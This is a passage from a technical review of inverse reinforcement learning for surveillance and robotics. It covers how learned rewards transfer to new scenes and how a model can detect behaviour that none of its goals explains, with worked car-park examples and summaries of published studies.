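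In *Activity Forecasting*, Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012) applied this idea to surveillance video. Labelling software estimated how likely each part of the image was to be grass, pavement, sidewalk, curb, gravel, fence, building, car or person. The researchers projected these estimates onto a map of the ground and added features for the distance to each kind of object. The reward for standing in a place is a weighted sum of all these features, plus a constant for the time spent, and maximum-entropy IRL learns the weights.

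Suppose the learned weights are −1 for each square of pavement and −1.5 for each square of driving lane. At a new site, people can reach the entrance along 8 squares of pavement or across 6 squares of lane. The routes' rewards total −8 and −9, so the model predicts, without any recordings from that site, that 73% of people will keep to the pavement.

The study used 92 videos of two outdoor scenes, in which people walked to a car, walked away from one or passed through. Given a person's start and destination, the model typically assigned a probability of 20% to the person's actual next step (converted from its log loss). A model that used only the features of neighbouring squares assigned 14%, one that counted past movements at each location assigned 12%, and random guessing gave 11%. The counting model did little better than guessing because most locations had too few recorded walks.

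To test transfer, Kitani and colleagues learned the weights in one scene and used them to forecast paths in the other. They measured the average distance between the forecast paths and the real one, in pixels on the ground map:

| | Error in scene A | Error in scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights learned in scene A | 9.85 | 7.49 |
| Weights learned in scene B | 10.44 | 8.98 |

In scene A, weights learned in scene B did 6% worse than the scene's own. In scene B, weights learned in scene A did 17% better, which the researchers attribute to scene A having more training data (56 videos against 36). For these two scenes, the amount of data apparently mattered more than where it came from. The transfer test didn't include a simpler method for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the learned weights. A planner that took the shortest walkable path might also have done fairly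 well.

The model's method for choosing candidate destinations also transfers to new scenes. For people walking to a car, it places candidates around the outline of every car the software detects, so the list changes when somebody parks in a new spot. For the other two activities, the candidates lie along the edge of the scene. A bicycle rack in the middle of the scene isn't on either list, and none of the nine labels is for bicycle racks. The labelling software would have to label it as something else, perhaps a fence, and the model would then give it the weight for fences.

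A feature's weight can also combine several reasons that happened to coincide during training. If people avoid the driving lane because of traffic, the lane's weight will be too low at a site where it is closed to cars. This error occurs even when the lane is correctly labelled, because people were avoiding the traffic rather than the surface.

Kitani and colleagues used the same model to repair noisy tracks by filling gaps with the paths that the reward makes likely. For one tracker that often lost people, this reduced the average error from 52.1 pixels to 1.4. This is a large improvement for ordinary walks, but in surveillance the repair could erase evidence of unusual behaviour. If someone leaves the path while the tracker has lost them, the repaired track may show an ordinary walk along the pavement. Analysts looking for unusual behaviour should also keep the raw detections.

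### New roads and new hazards

A later test compared hand-chosen features with a reward that a neural network learned without them. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, learned rewards from recorded traffic at roundabouts and tested them at merging sites with different road layouts. Their reward is a weighted sum of terms for speed relative to the limit, forward and sideways acceleration, and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). When two cars interact, it also includes how close they are about to get.

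Their software estimates the sum $Z$ over possible trajectories from a sample of plausible ones. To generate the sample, it finds collision-free paths that stay near the lane centres, smooths them into curves a car can follow, then gives each path several speed profiles. The comparison included two other IRL methods that used the same features, and guided cost learning, a 2016 method in which one neural network represents the reward and another represents the policy. The errors below are average distances, in metres, from the real trajectory.

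| Method | Driving alone, familiar site | Driving alone, new site | Merging, familiar site | Merging, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured method, with sampled trajectories | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| IRL using only the best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| IRL using a local approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

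For cars driving alone, the error of guided cost learning grew more than twelvefold at the new site, to 46.70 metres, which is large enough to put the predicted car off the road. The structured method's error more than tripled but stayed below a metre. For merging cars, the structured method's error hardly rose.

The table doesn't show that neural rewards in general transfer badly. Guided cost learning already had about 18 times the structured method's error at the familiar site, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the training sets were too small for it, with only 80 trajectories of cars driving alone. The network also had to learn directly from the trajectories, while the other methods started with features that mean the same thing on every road. The result is now mainly useful as a warning about training flexible models on little data.

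The structured method also benefited from the software that generates its candidate trajectories, not just from the learned reward. At a new site, these trajectories already follow the new lanes and avoid collisions, so even a poor reward would lead to a sensible choice. This helps in forecasting ordinary traffic, but it is a drawback for surveillance because a car driving the wrong way around the roundabout may resemble none of the generated trajectories.

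*Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Minimum-Exposure Paths in Spatiotemporally Varying Scalar Fields* (Ballentine and Cowlagi, 2025) kept the map the same but changed the hazards on it. It simulated a vehicle crossing a 25-by-25 grid of points to a fixed corner. Each point has a threat level, and the training paths are the ones with the lowest total threat. The reward has only two weights, one for the threat at the next point and one for that point's distance from the goal. A neural network learns the policy for those weights.

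In one example on the training field, the learned policy's paths had at most about 15% more total threat than the best possible paths. On a field the network had not seen, the excess was small from some starting points but about 30% from many others. The abstract describes this as low error, which is generous. The test used only one new field, and the researchers expect better results from training on several different fields.

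Much of the loss probably comes from the network's limited input, which covers only the vehicle's current point and its immediate neighbours. A band of high threat three moves away isn't included. The network can learn which local patterns tend to precede high threat on the training field, but those patterns may not precede it on a new field. The two reward weights don't have this problem, since a planner could combine them with the complete new map. Ballentine and Cowlagi don't report that test, so their 30% is better evidence of how a policy transfers than of how a reward does.

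### Averaging the rewards that fit

Even with good features, many rewards explain the recordings equally well. Analysts usually take whichever one the software finds, which works if it happens to be close to the true reward. A very cautious analyst could instead plan for the worst reward in the set. As a compromise, Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy that loses the least on average over all the rewards that fit.

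This sounds expensive, since there are infinitely many of them, but the calculation simplifies. Let $V^{\pi}(r)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the reward function $r$. The loss from using a policy $\pi'$ is the best achievable total minus $V^{\pi'}(r)$. The best achievable total doesn't depend on $\pi'$, and $V^{\pi'}(r)$ is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, so its average over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function $\bar r$:

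$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(r) - V^{\pi'}(r)\Big] = \text{constant} - V^{\pi'}(\bar r)$$

The analyst therefore needs to plan only once, using the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the reward centroid.

Averaging over rewards requires a prior, a rule for how much each reward counts. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the obvious choice, counting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally, favours some policies over others before any data are seen. Their own prior instead limits the long-run value of each state and how much a person loses by taking a worse action there, and it counts all rewards within these limits equally. Every policy that the behavioural model allows then starts with the same weight, except policies that give some action an extremely low probability.

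With this prior, the average under maximum causal entropy is the logarithm of the recorded probability of each action. This is the same reward that reproduces any recorded policy but contains nothing about shops or buses. Every other reward that fits differs from it by a potential. Under the prior, a potential of +3 on the ramp is as plausible as one of −3, so the potentials cancel out in the average. If people always act optimally, the average is 1 for the recorded action and 0 for any other action in the same state.

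In the example of the ramp and the steps, walkers split evenly between the two, so either first move has an average reward of $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. The second move is the only one available, so its reward is $\log 1$, or zero. When the side door opens, the routes through it and up the steps both total −0.69, so the forecast is 50% for each. The reward of −1 per move gave 73% for the side door, and the altered reward with the potential gave 12%. The average reward avoids the worst error, but it includes no penalty for walking, so it can't predict that people will prefer the shorter route.

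Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the average reward in the original environment also gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward, if the behavioural model is right. In a changed environment, the policy has the lowest average loss under their prior. This does not show how well it works for the particular people in the recordings, who have one reward rather than an average of all possible rewards. They also acknowledge that Fu, Luo and Levine had already found that the logarithmic reward could lead to errors in new environments.

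Their simulations illustrate the method but do not measure its accuracy. The researchers reversed the direction keys on a 10-by-10 grid, so that the action "left" moved right. The policy planned with the average reward tried to repeat the recorded actions in the recorded squares as often as possible. The researchers compared this policy with one designed to mimic the old behaviour, not with the choices of somebody whose goals they knew.

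The method also needs the same list of states and actions before and after the change. It can handle a new fence in the car park, but not a different car park, where none of the squares correspond. The formula for maximum causal entropy also assumes that every square has been visited. In practice, the software avoids taking the logarithm of zero by replacing any missing probability with a minimum that the analyst chooses. With a minimum of 0.001, every action in an unvisited square gets a reward of −6.9, so a route across six such squares totals −41. The forecast for a new short cut then depends mostly on the chosen minimum.

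### Caution away from the recordings

Low rewards for unfamiliar squares can also be deliberate. Azad and colleagues start from a successor representation, a running total of the features that an agent can expect to encounter from now on:

$$M(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[M(s',a')]$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of features of the current state and action, and $M(s',a')$ is the same kind of total from the next step onward. The software learns the vector $M$ from the demonstrations and uses its length as the reward. Earlier research had found that this length reflects how often an agent visits a state. SR-Reward is therefore closer to a measure of how familiar a state is than of what the demonstrator wanted.

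The training also uses the slightly perturbed copies of the demonstrations described earlier. The target reward for a copy at distance $d$ from the original is the original reward multiplied by $\exp(-d/\sigma^2)$. The analyst chooses $\sigma$, which controls how quickly behaviour stops counting as familiar as that distance grows. Azad and colleagues used $\sigma=0.3$ and $\sigma=3$ for different simulated robots. At a distance of 0.2, a copy keeps 11% of the reward with $\sigma=0.3$ and 98% with $\sigma=3$.

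This works well for controlling a robot. Azad and colleagues compared a robot trained with SR-Reward with one that simply copied the recorded actions, on three simulated tasks with varying start and goal positions. Out of a maximum of 100, the SR-Reward robot scored 97 to the other's 92 at picking up a cube, 71 to 51 at stacking cubes, and 52 to 20 at turning a tap. It had not practised these tasks by trial and error, so staying near the demonstrations kept it in situations where the effects of its actions were known.

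An observer can't use caution in the same way, because the person on camera has already chosen. In the fence example, the route around the fence has a reward of −10, and the route through the gap has a true reward of −6 if people don't mind the gap. Suppose a cautious method scores the unfamiliar gap route at −20. A delivery robot that plans with this reward goes around the fence and loses 4 points, which is a small loss for avoiding a possible hazard. Someone who uses the same reward to forecast pedestrians will predict that only about 0.005% of them will go through the gap, when in fact 98% will.

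The cautious reward gives places nobody visited the same low score as places people don't want to go. This rarely matters for a robot, which should stay away from both. In surveillance, it can make the first customer at a parcel locker look like an intruder.

The perturbed copies correct a cautious reward only near the demonstrations and can leave rewards further away much too high. An observer could therefore get an alarm for a slight detour and none for behaviour unlike anything in the recordings. Azad and colleagues didn't test SR-Reward as a detector, so how often this would happen is unknown.

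### Matching new objects to familiar ones

A person who saw somebody walk to a new parcel locker would understand that it serves much the same purpose as a shop counter. Amin and colleagues try to give robots this kind of understanding. Their method, GIFT, keeps the learned reward unchanged and calculates it as if each unfamiliar object were a familiar one that plays the same role.

GPT-4o, a language model, does the matching. It first compares a person's demonstrations with reference movements in the same scene, such as those of a shortest-path planner, and describes the intention that explains the difference. If the person packs a paintbrush and a sketchbook, the intention might be "pack art supplies". The model then turns the intention into a question about objects, such as whether something is an art supply. Finally, it matches each new object to one from training or marks it as irrelevant.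 For example, it matches modelling clay to a paintbrush, so the robot packs the clay.

The person's intention determines which objects count as similar. If they had wanted to set aside painting supplies, an easel would match the paintbrush but modelling clay would not. A measure based on appearance can't make this distinction. In the tests, one such measure rated a broomstick as similar to a paintbrush, and a measure based on words rated a toothbrush as similar to it. Both rated modelling clay as less similar. Changing the cut-off can't fix this, because any cut-off that includes the clay also includes the broomstick or the toothbrush.

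Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on a simulated robot arm with four tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping things away from a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. They divided more than 50 objects into training and test sets. Each method then predicted which of two movements the person would prefer, for 250 pairs per scene. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on the first two tasks and by 20% on the other two. One competing method used the same language model without the inferred intention and often failed to recognise relevant objects, so the intention added something beyond the model's general knowledge.

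In a smaller test with a real robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured modelling clay for the art bag and a phone for the drawer of valuables, but the researchers had given it the names of the objects. A camera system would first have to identify the objects itself, for example by recognising a grey box in the corner as a parcel locker, and a mistake could lead to the box being assigned the wrong role.

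GIFT's main weakness is that it neither estimates confidence in the intention it infers nor abstains when that confidence would be low. Its language model may describe the same demonstrations too narrowly or too broadly. For example, from recordings of people walking to a shop, it might infer that they want to buy something or that they want to collect something. A locker for prepaid parcels is relevant only if the inferred intention is to collect something.

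The paper includes an error bound meant to address the worry that matching could distort the reward. If $K_t$ is the similarity between the real state at step $t$ and its familiar substitute, on a scale from 0 to 1, the total reward changes by at most

$$L\sum_t (1-K_t)$$

where $L$ limits how fast the learned reward can change as similarity falls. This is less reassuring than it looks. The bound compares the score after matching with the score that the same reward function would have given to the unfamiliar object directly, which the researchers themselves warn may be arbitrary. Being close to an arbitrary number isn't evidence of being right. The bound also assumes a graded measure of similarity, while the software that they tested decides only whether an object is relevant.

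GIFT would need further changes to work for surveillance. Its demonstrator deliberately shows the robot one task, and everything the robot sees serves that intention. A car park contains hundreds of people with different intentions, none of whom is trying to teach anything. Newer language models would probably match objects better than GPT-4o, but that wouldn't reveal what a stranger intends.

### New surroundings, familiar goals

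All the tests of transfer described here changed the surroundings or the objects but kept the goals much the same. The two scenes in the pedestrian study contained the same three activities. For each recorded car, Wu and colleagues considered only trajectories with the same start and end, so the method did not have to infer the driver's destination. The simulated vehicle in Ballentine and Cowlagi's study always headed for the same corner. The GIFT test introduced new art supplies, but the person still wanted to pack art supplies.

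These results support using learned weights to forecast routes to a new destination that the analyst already knows about. For example, if a car park has a new bicycle rack and the analyst adds it as a destination, the weights for pavement and driving lane can help forecast how people will walk there before the camera has recorded any cyclists. The weights don't reveal that the rack exists or that anyone wants to reach it, which is the separate problem of inferring a new goal.

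A reward that transfers well could make a misreading more convincing. For example, the rack might stand among parked cars at a site where the model has forecast ordinary walks accurately for months. The model places possible destinations around every car it detects, so a cyclist's track would lead almost exactly to one of them, and the software would report a person walking to their car. A thief's track to the same car would fit that explanation even better.

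## How can a model tell that none of its explanations fits?

The bicycle-rack model went wrong because its three destinations had to share all the probability. An analyst can prevent this by adding a fourth explanation, "something else", with a small starting probability and a way to calculate how likely each track is under it. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of "something else" along with those of the three destinations.

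### Adding an "other" explanation

Random wandering can serve as the fourth explanation. Suppose the analyst gives it a starting probability of 1% and divides the remaining 99% equally among the shop, the office and the bus stop. Multiplying by the probabilities of the cyclist's five moves gives about $9.8\times10^{-6}$ for wandering and $1.0\times10^{-7}$ for the three destinations combined. After rescaling, wandering has a probability of 98.9% and the shop has 1.0%. For the ordinary shopper, whose moves each have a probability of 0.5 under the shop, wandering gets only 0.09%, so the extra explanation has little effect when a known goal fits.

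The 98.9% depends heavily on how the analyst defines "other". Wandering gives each move a probability of 0.25 because the grid allows four moves. If the analyst also allows diagonal steps and pauses, wandering has nine options with a probability of 0.11 each, and "other" gets 62% with the same figures for the known goals. With twenty options, "other" gets 3% and stays there however long the cyclist walks, because each move is exactly as likely under wandering as under a trip to the shop. The starting probability of "other" matters less. With four moves, cutting it from 1% to 0.1% still leaves "other" with 90%.

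Small misfits add up over long tracks. Someone who strolls to the shop and looks around on the way might make moves that each have a probability of 0.2 if the shop is the goal. Each move is only 1.25 times as likely under wandering, but over 20 moves the ratio grows to 87, and the probability of "other" reaches 72% even though the person is going to the shop.

Long tracks can also hide a misfit. The thief's walk, for example, matches a trip to the bus stop except for three steps beside a car. If the ordinary steps have a probability of 0.5 under the bus stop and the odd ones 0.01, each odd step favours wandering by a factor of 25 and each ordinary step favours the bus stop by a factor of 2. Fourteen ordinary steps are enough to cancel the three odd ones. A test on only the last five moves, three of them odd, would give "other" a probability of 99%.

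Wandering is also a poor description of someone who walks purposefully to an unlisted place. The analyst could instead define "other" as a trip to any square in the car park. Suppose there are 400 squares, and each of the cyclist's moves has a probability of 0.5 for someone heading to one of the ten squares around the rack. This version gives five moves about the same probability as wandering does, and ten moves about 26 times the probability. But it is worse at recognising people who loiter.

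An analyst can check a definition of "other" by removing the bus stop from the list of destinations and running the model on recorded walks to the bus stop, the shop and the office. The share of bus stop walks labelled "other" shows how well the model detects that particular missing goal, while the share of shop and office walks labelled "other" is its false alarm rate. Repeating this for each destination gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on where the missing goal lies.

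### The rationality coefficient

Random wandering is also a special case of noisy optimality. As in Zheng and colleagues' formula, each action's probability is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient and $Q$ is the action's total future reward under a given goal. Wandering corresponds to $\beta=0$. Zheng and colleagues used $\beta$ to keep unreliable actions from distorting the learned reward, but software can also estimate it while somebody is walking, to measure how well the model explains their behaviour.

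Suppose each step costs one point and the shop lies due north. A step in any other direction makes the trip two steps longer. With $\beta=1$, the model gives the step north a probability of 71% and each other step 9.6%. With $\beta=0$, each of the four steps has a probability of 25%. If the two values of $\beta$ start out equally probable, the forecast probability of a step north is 48%. A visitor then walks five squares south. Each of these steps is 2.6 times as likely under $\beta=0$ as under $\beta=1$, so the probability of $\beta=0$ rises to 99% and the forecast for a step north drops to 25%. If the visitor then turns around and walks five squares north, the forecast rises to 53%.

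When $\beta$ is zero, the track provides no information about the goal, so the probabilities of the goals return to their starting proportions. For the cyclist, if $\beta=0$ has a starting probability of 1%, the shop ends up at 34% and the other two destinations at 33% each. But each destination also ends up at about a third when somebody has just left their car and taken a path common to all three. The software therefore has to show the estimate of $\beta$ as well, which is low when no goal fits and high when several fit.

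*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to help a small drone avoid a walking person. The software updates the probabilities of about ten values of $\beta$ after each observed movement. Between updates it moves the probabilities slightly back towards equality, so old movements gradually lose influence. This would help with the thief, because earlier ordinary steps would no longer fully cancel the recent odd ones. The software uses the probabilities to forecast where the person might go, and the drone rejects any planned position with a collision probability above 1%.

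The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them with a simulated drone. They compared inferred values of $\beta$ with fixed values of 0.05, which makes people look almost random, and 10, which makes them look almost perfectly purposeful.

| Setting | Distance kept from the person | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct walk to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
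| Detour around a coffee spill unknown to the software | Greatest with inferred $\beta$ | Shortest with inferred $\beta$ |
| Walk to two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred $\beta$ |

The last setting is closest to the bicycle rack, and there the method saved time but didn't increase the drone's distance from the person. The study measured the drone's behaviour rather than the accuracy of $\beta$ as a detector, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for people walking to known goals.

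The drone with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 made the widest forecasts, yet it passed closer to people than the drone with inferred $\beta$ in the coffee-spill setting. This may be because a very low $\beta$ describes aimless walking, which doesn't get people very far. After 16 random steps on a grid, a walker is typically about 4 squares from the start, while a cyclist who goes straight to the rack is 16 squares away. An operator who used a low-$\beta$ forecast to choose the next camera could pick one much too close to where the cyclist was last seen.

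### A robot arm with a missing feature

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method from destinations to rewards. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The software considered 19 combinations of weights for three features: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It tried each combination with nine values of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 100. All the weight combinations had the same overall size, because doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ would give identical probabilities.

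When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights with a high $\beta$. They then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but distance from the body was not one of the features. The software gave low values of $\beta$ for every combination of weights, and no combination stood out. An analyst would want the same result for the cyclist.

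The method failed when the researchers changed the starting position. Some routes that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the software inferred with high confidence that the laptop was the reason. A car-park model makes the same kind of mistake if it infers that people dislike the driving lane when they are avoiding traffic.

The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The software added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole movement, so it scored lowering the cup immediately as best. Most people lowered it gradually, so individual demonstrations fitted poorly even though the right feature was available. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong behavioural model. The software identified the goal clearly only when it combined all 12 demonstrations, which helped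 because everybody had the same instructions. An analyst usually doesn't know which visitors share a goal.

The researchers also tested a version that learns from people pushing the moving arm to correct it. This version has an "other" explanation, a variable that indicates whether any of the known features can explain the push. They calibrated it on pushes from 12 people, knowing what each push was meant to correct. Another 12 people then corrected the arm in four tasks. When the relevant feature was missing, the arm's movements ended up closer to the intended ones than with a method that learned from every push. The two methods did about equally well when the feature was present.

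As in the car park, the result depends on how widely "other" spreads its probability. Bobu and colleagues model an unexplained push as random variation around the arm's current plan. For one feature that changes by an amount $d$, the probability density is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{\pi}}\,\exp(-\nu d^2)$$

where a larger $\nu$ means a narrower spread. For a change of one unit, the density is 0.06 with $\nu=0.01$, 0.24 with $\nu=0.5$ and 0.00008 with $\nu=10$. If the spread is much too wide or much too narrow, "other" almost never wins and the robot learns from pushes it doesn't understand. The researchers could set $\nu$ using labelled examples of unexplained pushes. Surveillance analysts rarely have labelled examples of new goals, so the test of removing a known destination is probably the nearest substitute.

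More flexible rewards make it harder to detect that no explanation fits. Bobu and colleagues warn that in a large hypothesis space, some wrong reward may explain almost any single demonstration. An analyst who refits a neural-network reward to each new track would find very little misfit, because the network can adapt to the track. So the reward has to stay fixed while the software tests whether it explains the new behaviour.

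### Unpredictable people and unfamiliar behaviour

A retired person who goes out at a different time each day stays hard to predict however long the recordings are. Researchers call the uncertainty from such random variation aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data and should shrink as the data grow. For example, someone who arrives through a newly opened entrance is hard to predict because the recordings contain no similar visits. In principle, high epistemic uncertainty should be a good sign of new behaviour.

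Wen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty for Human Mobility and Anomaly Detection*, tested this with a detector called USTAD. It turns GPS data into a sequence of stays of at least five minutes, each described by its position, type of place, day, start time and duration, plus a summary of the trip there. USTAD trains a neural network to reconstruct hidden stays from the others.

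For numerical details such as the start time, the network predicts both a value $\hat y$ and its own typical error $\sigma$. Training minimises

$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

where $y$ is the true value. If someone arrives three hours later than predicted, the first term is 18 for a person with a typical error of half an hour, and 0.5 for a person with a typical error of three hours. The second term stops the network from treating everyone as unpredictable. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the software runs the network 50 times, each time switching off a random 5% or so of its units, and measures how much the predictions vary. When Wen and colleagues increased the training data from one week to three, this variation fell by 87% for start times but by only 7% for the type of place.

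In tests on three sets of simulated data, each covering 20,000 people over two months, USTAD detected people with anomalous behaviour with an AUC of 0.82, 0.83 and 0.73. The best competing method on each set scored 0.76, 0.72 and 0.70. Finding individual anomalous stays was much harder because they were so rare. One set had only 892 among 3.1 million stays, and USTAD's precision on it, averaged over different levels of recall, was about 2%.

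Epistemic uncertainty was bad at detecting new behaviour, so USTAD's final score leaves it out. Wen and colleagues inserted several kinds of artificial anomaly and measured the AUC of three possible scores. Prediction loss measures how badly the network predicted a stay, after allowing for random variation. The distance score compares the network's internal representation of the stay with its nearest neighbours in the training data.

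| Inserted behaviour | Prediction loss | Epistemic uncertainty | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people's days swapped | 0.957 | 0.608 | 0.692 |
| Places shuffled over six days | 0.768 | 0.615 | 0.726 |
| Many quick visits to random places | 0.986 | 0.780 | 0.955 |
| All types, including single altered stays | 0.899 | 0.676 | 0.794 |

The network's design explains part of this result. It predicts a hidden stay from the stays around it, so its uncertainty depends on whether those stays are familiar. If an office worker with a regular routine goes somewhere new one morning, all 50 runs may predict that the person is at work. The prediction is wrong, but the epistemic uncertainty is low. Prediction loss detects the error because it compares the prediction with the place the person actually went. The final score is the larger of prediction loss and distance, after both are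 put on a common scale. Its AUC on all the inserted types is 0.902, only slightly better than that of prediction loss alone.

Agreement among separate models can also be misleading. In the fence example, ten models that start with a weight of zero for the gap all keep that weight, so they forecast that 98% of people will use the gap. Their agreement comes from the shared starting value, not from the recordings. The runs in USTAD and the ten heads of Oh and Iyengar's detector share even more, because in each system they use most of the same trained network.

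### Failed plans and mistaken beliefs

A poor fit doesn't always mean a new goal. Suppose an employee walks towards the office, remembers that their badge is in the car, and takes ten steps back. If each of those steps has a probability of 0.1 for someone going to the office, the probability of "other" rises to 99.7%, although the employee's final destination hasn't changed. A better model would treat the walk back to the car as one change of plan. If such a change has a probability of 2% and each step after it has a probability of 0.5, the probability of "other" is only about 0.15%.

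*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* presents a method of this kind, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It assumes that people plan a limited distance ahead, carry out that part, and then plan again. The method keeps a collection of possible goals and partial plans, extends the plans as new actions come in, and drops those that no longer match the actions. This lets it recognise a goal even when the person has made the goal impossible to reach.

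The researchers tested the software in a maze where agents use keys to open doors and collect gems. In one run, the agent walked past the door to the red gem and used its first key on a door that brought it closer to the blue gem. It couldn't reach the blue gem, but the software still identified that gem as the goal. In another run, the agent turned back for a second key. Bayesian IRL continued to favour the wrong gem after this, because its model of random mistakes treats undoing earlier steps as fairly likely.

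Eight people also judged the agent's goal in ten such runs. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and at 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL. This was a small pilot study, but the method also did reasonably well on runs by five human players. Three quarters of the way through these runs, it ranked the right goal first in 79% of those with three possible goals and 73% of those with five.

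The method still covers only a finite list of goals, so it could classify the cyclist as a shopper who plans badly, especially if the analyst allows for very poor planning. Allowing for poorer planning reduces false reports of novelty but makes real novelty easier to miss.

A model can include mistaken beliefs as separate explanations. For the employee who goes to the weekday entrance on a Saturday, the analyst can add "going to the office and believing that this door is open". If this explanation gives each step a probability of 0.5, it makes ten steps about 1,000 times more probable than random wandering does. However, someone checking whether the door is locked would take the same route. The added explanation accounts for the track without a new goal, but it doesn't show that the person was mistaken.

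### Hidden information and gaps in the track

The method of Benac and colleagues can also show where the recordings might be missing information that people acted on, such as a display showing that one of two buses is late. It first fits one reward to all the recorded tracks and keeps it fixed. For each track, it then looks for the smallest set of extra rewards, attached to particular regions, that would make the person's actions look close to optimal.

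In one simulation, agents turned left or right in a central area depending on a fact that wasn't in the recordings. Standard IRL matched 67.9% of the actions in that area and almost all of those elsewhere. Adding the extra rewards raised the match in the central area to 99.6%, and the software placed them mainly where the agents made their choice. The extra rewards were also larger when more information was missing, averaging 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns and 2.7 when each turn depended on a separate fact.

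With all the recorded information, the method also raised the match with doctors' decisions in intensive care records from 63% to 89%. When the software had only the time of each decision, it needed extra rewards more than twice as large. The software chooses the extra rewards after seeing what each doctor did, so the higher match isn't evidence of better forecasting. With large enough extra rewards, it could explain any track, including a thief's.

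In a car park, the location and size of the extra rewards might still help to separate missing information from a new goal. If the model needs small extra rewards to explain many visitors' behaviour at the square where they can first see the bus display, it probably lacks information that they all have. If it needs large extra rewards along most of one visitor's route, a new goal is more plausible. Benac and colleagues didn't test this use.

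A track can also have a gap because the camera loses sight of someone. Suppose a visitor disappears behind a van for four moves and reappears two squares further north. A shopper who steps north with probability 0.7, and in each other direction with probability 0.1, has a 20% chance of being there after four moves. A random wanderer has a 6% chance, so the gap favours the shopper by about 3 to 1. If the tracker fills the gap with two steps straight north, the probabilities become 49% and 6%, which favours the shopper by about 8 to 1. The software should add up the probabilities of all the paths that could fit in the gap, since the person could have taken any of them.

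This calculation assumes that the gap carries no information about the goal, which is reasonable for a parked van but less so for a ship that stops transmitting its position. Singh, Fowdur and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Graph and Deep Learning Uncertainties to Detect Anomalous Trajectories*, therefore treat the loss of an AIS signal as an anomaly in its own right. Their separate classifier, trained on historical data from the Baltic Sea, recognises such losses and estimates its own uncertainty. They note that a transponder might be off because of piracy, illegal fishing or rough conditions, so a detected loss of signal still needs an explanation.

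### Known, new or undecided

A poor fit can have many causes, so a model should allow a third outcome, "undecided", as well as "known" and "new". It can use this outcome when the answer depends on assumptions that the analyst can't justify. For example, the analyst could run the car-park model with both the four-option and the nine-option version of wandering. A track counts as known if "other" is below 5% in both versions, new if "other" is above 95% in both, and undecided otherwise.

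| Track | "Other" with four options | "Other" with nine options | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shopper, 5 moves | 0.09% | 0.002% | Known |
| Cyclist, 5 moves | 98.9% | 62% | Undecided |
| Cyclist, 10 moves | Over 99.9% | 98.9% | New |
| Strolling shopper, 20 moves | 72% | Under 0.001% | Undecided |

The cyclist's case becomes clear after a few more moves, so unless it is urgent, the software can wait before asking anyone to look. The stroller's case doesn't, because the two versions' results differ more as the track gets longer. A more complete system would also run versions that allow for changes of plan, mistaken beliefs and different ways of filling gaps. If the decision changes between reasonable versions, the software should send the track to a person.

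Wen and colleagues found that setting uncertain cases aside can make the remaining predictions more accurate. Excluding the 5% with the highest total uncertainty reduced the average error in the predicted length of a stay from 37 to 21 minutes in one simulated data set and from 143 to 60 minutes in another. At a car park with 1,000 visitors a day, this would mean reviewing 50 tracks a day. Many of those tracks could belong to people whose habits are merely irregular, because the ranking combines both kinds of uncertainty.

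Behaviour is labelled "known" if a listed explanation fits it and "new" if none does. A thief who walks like a shopper is therefore labelled known, while a cyclist using a rack and someone testing locked doors are both labelled new. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification when $\beta$ is low for every reward it considers. A camera operator usually can't ask the visitor, but can watch the original video and check whether the site has changed. The video would clearly show the bicycle rack, but a reviewer who sees only the track on a grid has little more information than the model had.

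## How can a model learn a goal it has not seen before?

An operator who spots the bicycle rack in the video can easily add it to the list of destinations. This is less practical with hundreds of cameras, or when people share a goal that isn't a single place on the map. Several methods let the software add the goal instead. Some look for tracks that no existing reward explains, and others build on what the software learned from different tasks. Nearly all need at least one recorded example of the new goal.

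### Grouping tracks by reward

Multi-intention IRL assumes that the recordings show people with different goals, and it learns a separate reward for each goal. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of surveillance at a train station, where travellers buy tickets and go to their trains, while people picking up a passenger wait where they can be seen. The recorded movements aren't labelled, so the software has to work out both which people share a goal and what each goal is.

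A model can learn a new goal by alternating between two steps. Starting from random rewards, it calculates the probability that each track belongs to each group, as in goal recognition. It then refits each group's reward, weighting each track by that probability, so a track with a 70% probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a track.

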